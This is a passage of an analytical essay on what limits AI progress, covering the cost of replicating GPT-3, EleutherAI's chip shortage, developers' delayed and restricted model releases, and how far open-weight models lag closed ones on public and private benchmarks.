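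The costs in the two worked examples differ by a factor of almost nine, and only part of that comes from skill. Needing fewer experiments accounts for a factor of 2.5 and using the chips better for about 1.7, so on these numbers skill alone cuts the cost to roughly a quarter. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from owning hardware instead of renting it. Cottier counts this under talent because the most talented teams tend to work where the chips are, but a brilliant team at a university would still have had to rent its hardware.

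Money and talent can replace each other to a fair extent, so it would be wrong to model progress as limited only by whichever is scarcer. But even a highly skilled team must pay for at least one good training run, and Cottier doubted that a team with no relevant experience could make up for its inexperience just by paying for more failed attempts.

### Did EleutherAI lack chips or the desire to go on?

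EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier counts this as a failed replication and blames a lack of chips. cfoster0, a commenter on his study who took part in the EleutherAI community, disagrees, saying the group had the compute but lacked the desire to do it and someone to lead the effort.

The group's own records from 2020 and 2021 mostly support Cottier. It started in July 2020 with free use of Google's TPUs, a type of AI chip. According to VentureBeat, the team concluded that these would not be enough to train a GPT-3-like model in under two years. In January 2021 CoreWeave, a cloud company, promised GPUs for a model on the scale of GPT-3. The deal involved no payment. CoreWeave wanted to test its hardware and learn what such training required, and EleutherAI would thank it prominently and publish the weights. By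 March a lead developer was telling members that the code was mostly stable and that they were mostly just waiting for hardware. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) reported having code that could scale to 175 billion parameters just as a global GPU shortage began.

CoreWeave finished its cluster in the second half of 2021, and EleutherAI began training GPT-NeoX by early November. The volunteers had therefore waited more than half a year for chips. Cottier estimates that the lack of free training code delayed the project by about two months and the lack of ready-made data by about four weeks, so the wait for chips was considerably longer than both delays together.

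EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter training run on the CoreWeave cluster took at least ten weeks, ending in late January 2022, and used about a sixth of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. At that pace, a full replication of GPT-3 would have occupied the same machines for more than a year. EleutherAI would have had enough compute only if CoreWeave had been willing to lend the cluster for that long, or to lend a larger one.

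The volunteers seem to have been skilled enough. They got about 38% of their chips' theoretical speed and used only a third of their compute on preliminary work. With those figures and a one-year rental discount, Cottier's formula gives a budget of about $2 million for GPT-3, which he thought only the top laboratories could manage. This somewhat overstates the volunteers' skill. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the team already had practice with smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky", and a model nine times larger would have been harder to run. Sid Black, the project's largest contributor, put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40–50%, and Cottier thought even that was optimistic.

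GPT-NeoX came reasonably close to GPT-3 in performance. In its release notice, EleutherAI (2022) reported that GPT-NeoX averaged 49.3% on a set of standard language tasks, against 54.0% for DaVinci, the full-size GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. The group later found a bug that had lowered GPT-NeoX's scores.

cfoster0's account fits better with what happened next. After the release, several leaders left for paid jobs or founded companies, and the group went quiet for months. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, had found that people won't do boring work they dislike unless someone pays them. Biderman came to a similar conclusion: the group was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for nothing, as EleutherAI recalled in a later history. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe volunteers who began enthusiastically,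 then drifted away or delivered their work late.

In July 2021, while still short of chips, EleutherAI wrote that building an open GPT-3 "was never our final ambition". Its members wanted a large model to study. By the end of 2022 other groups had released several models larger than EleutherAI's, including one of GPT-3's size, so it no longer had to build its own.

By then, replicating GPT-3 had also become much cheaper. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Cottier calculated that, under these laws, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens should match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. Renting the chips would cost about $1 million. He wrote in December 2022 that EleutherAI now seemed capable of replicating GPT-3 if it could collect enough text.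 That month EleutherAI instead released Pythia, a set of models with up to 13 billion parameters designed for studying how models change during training.

The two accounts are therefore right about different periods. Until late 2021, EleutherAI wanted to train a larger model and had the code, but it was waiting for chips. More GPUs would probably have produced that model. By late 2022, it could have obtained the means but no longer wanted to train one. The shortage may have caused some of this loss of interest, since volunteers are likely to leave during a year of waiting. The lack of a leader could support either account. cfoster0 treats leadership as a matter of will, but the leaders left partly because nobody was paying them. A few million dollars in 2021 would have helped with both the chips and the people.

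### The rising cost of the frontier

Since 2022 the cost of matching GPT-3 has kept falling, while the cost of a frontier model has risen steeply. In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. They estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train. At the same growth rate, a 2026 run would cost about $550 million, and they projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. These figures exclude staff. For the models they examined in detail, pay and company shares for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of development costs. That share is much larger than Cottier's earlier work had suggested, which strengthens the case that skilled people are a serious constraint alongside chips.

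Open-weight developers have spent far less on individual models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, ten times GPT-3's total, for less than half of GPT-3's estimated cost. As DeepSeek noted, the $5.6 million excludes its earlier research and experiments. The comparable figure in Cottier's table is therefore the $12 million, not the $49 million, and DeepSeek's figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to reach the same point.

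Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American computing power was ten to a hundred times greater than China's. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

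Lin also said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, whereas OpenAI could put a huge amount into research on its next models. If so, the more chips a developer with a limited supply uses to widen the use of its current model, the fewer it has to train a better one. This trade-off constrains a laboratory with fifty times the compute much less.

These statements are somewhat less credible because a developer that trails its rivals would rather blame its suppliers than its own research. But companies also have a reason to play down such a shortage, since they need to reassure investors and customers, and DeepSeek identified a specific weakness that it said more training compute should fix. Chips probably do limit how good the best Chinese models are, but it is less clear that they are the only limit. In the same interview in which he blamed the chip ban, Liang said that Chinese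 companies lacked the confidence to innovate and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital.

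## The view that willingness to deploy is scarce

Some people think that AI progress is limited by willingness to deploy, because developers hold back finished models and organisations leave available models unused. The public may wait months or years to use a model after it has been trained, even though its developer has already found the necessary chips, engineers and idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the point about organisations to the investor Garry Tan, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. Altman described a "product overhang", in which products lag so far behind what models can do that people would have a huge amount to build "even if the models got no better".

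Testing this claim would require data on who uses AI and for what. The complaint about developers is based on a few episodes, starting with GPT-2.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared misuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November. Four research organisations studied the model in the meantime.

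OpenAI conceded in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could already reproduce its work. It hoped to keep their number small at first and give everyone else time to think. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Two of the replicators were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that their copy took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They posted its weights before OpenAI had posted its own. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, planned to publish a replica too, but other researchers talked him out of it.

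In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, though he expected a copy to appear online within months. He argued that researchers and lawmakers should practise making such decisions while the stakes were low. In OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that withholding the model could no longer work as a safeguard, since OpenAI had already described it and motivated groups could rebuild it.

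The public seems to have lost little from the delay. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason to release the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted that it could not detect every case. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. By then, programmers were using an autocomplete tool that a start-up had built on GPT-2.

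The delay in releasing GPT-2 also did not slow the development of frontier models. In August 2019, while the full GPT-2 was still private, Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google held back for much longer. On January 28, 2020, it announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported that human raters had judged whether each reply made sense and whether the reply was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for a person, and did far better than other chatbots. Google offered no public demonstration, citing safety and bias.

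Meena's developers had wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, then joined the project's founder, Daniel De Freitas, and the team turned Meena into LaMDA, with more data and computing power. Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but would not open the chatbot to the public. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations, including one in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found their own chatbot company.

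OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told a staff meeting soon afterwards that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" (Slashdot, *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). By the end of January, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). On February 6 it announced Bard, which drew partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work. Google said there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

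This episode supports the view better than any other. Google can't have improved its technology much in those ten weeks, but it had become far more willing to release it. Its earlier caution was partly commercial, because search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion, and a chatbot that embarrassed Google could damage that business. The caution was probably sincere as well. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, called ethical concerns the most important reason for keeping LaMDA private, and thought everyone in the management chain was genuinely worried.

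Still, a public Meena in 2020 would have been a cruder product than ChatGPT. Meena's raters did not score whether its replies were true, which matters a great deal to a search company. Later tools that used LaMDA's technology sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. When Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in early 2023, it soon had to limit the length of conversations because some of the replies were disturbing. But ChatGPT also made things up, and it quickly attracted many users anyway.

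### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT's makers did not think it was much more capable than their earlier models. They fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

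OpenAI's new step was to train the model in conversation. People wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. Others ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI tuned the model to produce the kind they preferred. OpenAI (2022) illustrated the result with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier model, answered that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506.

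OpenAI also put ChatGPT on a free web page. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch. GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to get a million sign-ups, according to a figure from Altman cited in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. GPT-3 was a service for software developers, however, so the comparison favors ChatGPT. Altman later credited the tuning and the interface, not the underlying model (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*).

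Developers could buy access to the model for most of 2022, but none of them built ChatGPT before OpenAI did. Altman had expected someone to, and in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* he recalls repeatedly telling developers that people wanted to talk to these models, until OpenAI gave up waiting and did it itself. His account suggests that outsiders lacked the insight, but a reader of the transcript objected that OpenAI had long banned most of the interesting uses of chatbots on its service. If so, OpenAI's own unwillingness was part of the reason no one deployed such a chatbot sooner.

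Releasing a chatbot did not guarantee an audience. Meta released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called it boring "because it was made safe", according to *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI's ChatGPT*. For example, it would change the subject if a user brought up religion. Having a good chatbot was not enough either if the company didn't release it. Another commenter on the Altman interview wrote that Anthropic had trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT long before, but deliberately kept it for research even though the company believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

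ChatGPT combined a modestly improved model with a much better way of using it, and neither would have reached the public if OpenAI had not decided to release it. Willingness to deploy was the limiting factor for Google and Anthropic in 2022. Meta was willing to release a chatbot, but not one that people found interesting.

### How long finished models wait

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it already had a better model when it launched ChatGPT. It released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, after a wait that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put at 218 days in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Assuming that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February, they also estimated that about 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5, its public counterpart, on June 9, 2026.

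These figures overstate how long finished products went unreleased. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company spent the interval testing the model with more than 50 outside experts and training it further to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. ChatGPT did not exist in August 2022, so the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March differed from the one that had "finished training" seven months earlier.

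The waits also complicate comparisons with open-weight models. A reported lag of four months normally runs from one release to another. To find out how far apart the developers were when they finished training, one has to add the closed developer's wait and subtract the open developer's:

lag in training = lag in release + closed wait − open wait

A four-month lag between releases is about 122 days. If the closed developer waited 114 days before release, as with Mythos, and the open developer waited 30, the lag in training would be 122 + 114 − 30 = 206 days, or nearly seven months. If the closed developer instead waited 218 days, as with GPT-4, the lag in training would be 310 days, or a little over ten months. If both developers waited equally long, it would be four months, the same as the lag between releases.

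The 30 days is only an illustration, and the waits for two famous models may not be typical. Cloutier and colleagues count that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 213 days from 2022 to 2024. These figures do not suggest that the industry has become more reluctant to release models. But the adjustment means that a four-month lag in release may correspond to a considerably longer lag in the ability to build. People who only want to download a model can ignore the adjustment, since they had no access to the closed model before its release.

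Cloutier and colleagues argue that delaying a model's release for safety testing is not new, and they estimate that the delay for Mythos was shorter than the one for GPT-4. This answers a possible objection that open models appear to be catching up faster only because closed developers now spend longer on testing.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers now have options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic initially judged Mythos too dangerous for the public, mainly because it worried that attackers would use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In April 2026 it gave a preview to selected partners, including Apple, through Project Glasswing. In June it released two versions of one underlying model. According to gmagazine, the public version, Fable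 5, has classifiers, which are filters that catch dangerous requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and is available only to approved users.

Developers of open-weight models often announce a model, or offer it as a paid service, before they publish the weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish them 10 to 14 days later, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but never published those of Behemoth, the largest model of a later generation. RedMonk thinks the main reason for waiting has shifted from safety reviews to commercial considerations.

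A developer can also lose control of when its model's weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI first ran its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Reluctance and its lookalikes

Asking what would have brought a release forward helps distinguish reluctance from other causes of delay. Pressure from a competitor would have led Google to release sooner.

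Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 once it had safeguards it trusted, so better safeguards would presumably have shortened the wait. Building safeguards takes research and engineering, so the delay was partly due to a shortage of insight and skilled people. Anthropic could have released Mythos in April without them, and someone who holds the willingness view could count its refusal as reluctance. But in that case "more willingness" means accepting more risk, and whether that would count as progress depends on how much damage the model would have done.

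A shortage of chips is another part of the explanation. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers had to pay for usage separately until Anthropic had enough capacity to put the model back. Anthropic was willing to serve these customers but did not have enough chips to do it at a flat monthly price. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use as the Mythos preview, so an earlier release at the preview's price would have reached fewer people.

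Competition can encourage or discourage the release of a model. In an October 1, 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison reproduces, Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, before a rival did. His motive was to discourage other developers, since such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI did not return to open-weight language models until 2025, and the email does not show why it waited.

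### Public use and the frontier

The public gets nothing from a model while it is private, but its developer can still use it. According to Outlook Respawn, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5 to speed up protein design and to propose ideas in molecular biology that were later tested in experiments. Unreleased models have also produced new mathematics. Anthropic's early chatbot was useful for research on language models while nobody outside the company could talk to it.

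Holding back releases can also slow the frontier less directly. Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer because it would not release their work. Conversations with ChatGPT's users helped OpenAI improve GPT-4, and Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, argued that releasing a model, collecting feedback and refining it was the way to produce the most capable technology. A release also shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI gave fear of setting off a race as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, so it evidently thought its release date could affect how fast others moved.

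Releasing weights in particular may have very little effect on the frontier. Cottier guessed in 2022 that free access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward progress on practical tasks by about half a month, with a range of zero to two months. He expected no significant effect on the more basic abilities that come from training with more compute and data. The leading developers already had better models, so the weights of an older one would not help them much.

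Progress at the frontier would slow more if a new model were delayed for the developer's own staff as well as for customers, because the staff include the researchers building its successor. OpenAI now requires a review before employees can use a model from research, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A long wait at the first review would keep the model from those researchers.

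## How quickly open-weight models follow closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates for 2026 run from about two months to ten. They differ partly because people test different abilities, use different dates, and apply different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. All of the estimates compare public release dates, not the dates when training ended.

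### Working out a lag

Measuring the lag first requires scoring old and new models on the same scale. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) stops being useful within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right. A harder replacement can't distinguish between older models, because they all fail it. Most analysts therefore use a composite index, a single capability score estimated from results on many benchmarks.

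They then find the best open-weight model on a given date and look back for the first closed model that scored at least as well:

lag = date of the open-weight model − date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

Only open models that beat every earlier open model matter when measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applied this test to 324 open-weight models and found that 23 passed.

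The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came out 64 days after the first closed model at its level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4.

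Moonshot had announced the model on October 23, however, and counting from then gives 52 days. The shorter figure is better for judging how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic as a developer, but nobody could download the model until November, so the longer figure is better for people who want to do that.

Both figures also went out of date immediately, because a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. If open models always arrived 64 days behind and 90 days apart, the lag would swing between 64 and 154 days and average 109. The average lag at release and the average over the calendar could therefore differ by a month and a half for the same models.

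Nearly all of these figures are for Chinese developers' models. The top American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka estimated that it was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when Amazon released its weights on December 1, which put it about three months behind the top Chinese open-weight model.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The simplest composite index averages each model's percentage scores. This works only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, which is rare. Otherwise, a model tested mostly on easy benchmarks would look better than a stronger model tested on hard ones.

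Item response theory is a statistical method that deals with this problem. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task at the same time, using the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. With a set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has 88%.

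The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so software starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the actual results as closely as possible. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no tests, as long as other models link them. If a third model took both sets of tests, its results show how much harder the new model's tests are.

The units of capability scores are arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

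Any such score combines many abilities into one number. A model that writes excellent code but gets many facts wrong receives a middling score that describes neither skill, and the score changes if the mix of tests does. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis then changed the index's tests, giving more weight to whether models make up facts. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. New closed models and the new tests both contributed to that 18-point gap, but it isn't possible to tell from the totals alone how much each contributed.

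### The main estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, then measured the gap in time between the two curves at each score. An open model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was too small to be statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, so DeepSeek counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months.

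Epoch AI used a different procedure for the four-month estimate it published in May 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted the open model as having plausibly caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

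That rule is generous to open models, since one can lose in 94 samples out of 100 and still count as level. It suits someone who wants to say that open models are behind only when the evidence is strong. For a best guess of the lag, it is more natural to require the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, which raises Epoch's average from four months to six.

The size of the gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. The gap averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

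The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The first estimate's interval already included four months, the two estimation procedures differ, and the first estimate covers almost three years while the second covers five months.

Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using a different kind of measurement. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to these ratings. The trend for closed models had reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and the trend for open models was projected to get there about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy,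 but its figure is close to Epoch's.

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think it is a mistake to put all models on one scale. They divide language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use a separate set of benchmarks for each. They set the best result in an era to 100, average the benchmarks with equal weight, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6 months.

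SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and so only two reductions. In the second, the time fell by 44% if the agentic era began with Opus 4.5, or by 29% if it began with GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis prefers Opus 4.5 as the starting point because it was more reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own benchmarks. Catch-up has become faster on this measure, but the data don't support a figure as precise as half.

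### Why one model can have several lags

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier, while a 2024 report from Epoch AI put it about 16 months behind. The estimates differ because they compare it to different closed models. Raschka's counts from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and Epoch AI's counts from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

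The later scores in Epoch AI's October 2025 data show why both matches are defensible. Llama scored 128.05, almost the same as GPT-4o (128.42) and clearly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (122.11). The 16 months is roughly how long people waited for a downloadable model at least as good as GPT-4. The 71 days is how long closed models had already been at Llama's level when it was released. By Epoch's rule, Llama wasn't behind at all until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later, because the best closed model that July, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130 and Epoch counted the two-point difference as noise.

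The answers are so far apart because closed models improved slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster during that period, not smarter. If GPT-4's score is 126, the figure Epoch used in its comparison with DeepSeek-V2, the frontier gained about 2.4 points in 14 months. At that pace, an error of one point in an open model's score changes its lag by almost six months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier gained about one point a month, so the same error changes the lag by about one month. Lags from 2023 and 2024 are therefore much less certain than recent ones, which makes it hard to fit a trend through them.

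Different tests can also give different lags behind the same closed model. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and had caught up with it on Raschka's index. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until May. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and found that no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

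GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, has had the most thorough testing from different groups. These include two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
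| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber index, from CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall index, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agent benchmarks, from Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, from AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

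The developer's own figure is the most favorable. The two longest lags in AISI's and CAISI's results come from tests that are broader or require more consecutive steps.

### Public and private benchmarks

In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose organisers keep some or all of the questions secret. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 40% or 45% correct, and an open model passing it. The figures come from about 110 such lags across nine public and eight private benchmarks.

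The most likely explanation is benchmark-specific training. Answers to public benchmark questions end up on web pages, and then in a model's training text unless the developer filters them out. A developer can also write thousands of practice tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, or try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best scores. All of this raises the score more than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Closed developers can do the same, but they have more paying customers whose work shows them where a model fails, so they have less need to rely on public scores to guide development.

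Epoch AI itself gives this as a reason to think its four-month figure is too low. Kimi K3 raised similar doubts in July 2026. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected from the model's brittleness that Moonshot had been "benchmaxxing", meaning that it had tuned the model to the tests at the expense of more general ability. Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with Moonshot, but people with less at stake noticed something similar. Although Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly, they said, because Anthropic's software around the model was better.

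In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. The public benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, consists of real bugs and feature requests from well-known software projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. The private benchmark, PortBench, was written by CAISI and has not been published. Models have to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public benchmark and 5 times on the private one.

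Training for the public test does not explain all of that difference. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench, so PortBench probably measures a somewhat different skill, at which GPT-5.5 is very good. PortBench can also show larger differences between models, because none of them is close to a perfect score. By contrast, almost every model scored above 95% on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, and open and closed models looked nearly the same.

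Private benchmarks can also be unfair to open models. People who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's model through another company that hosts the same weights, instead of through the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the score drops, possibly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had reported. Some private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early and made the lag look longer.

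At least one recent test is an exception to the pattern of open-weight models trailing closed ones. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security built new web applications with deliberate flaws, so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did better than GLM-5.3.

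But each test application had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12. The best closed model in the test was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, and A Security didn't test anything from Anthropic. The models also worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, each with a list of leads to follow up, so they may not have needed the long-range planning at which GLM-5.2 did worst in AISI's tests. Still, the result shows that open models can match good closed ones on a narrow, useful job, even without having seen the test.

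### Cybersecurity and furniture

AISI ran two kinds of cyber tests. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as breaking cryptography or finding a weakness in a program, at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

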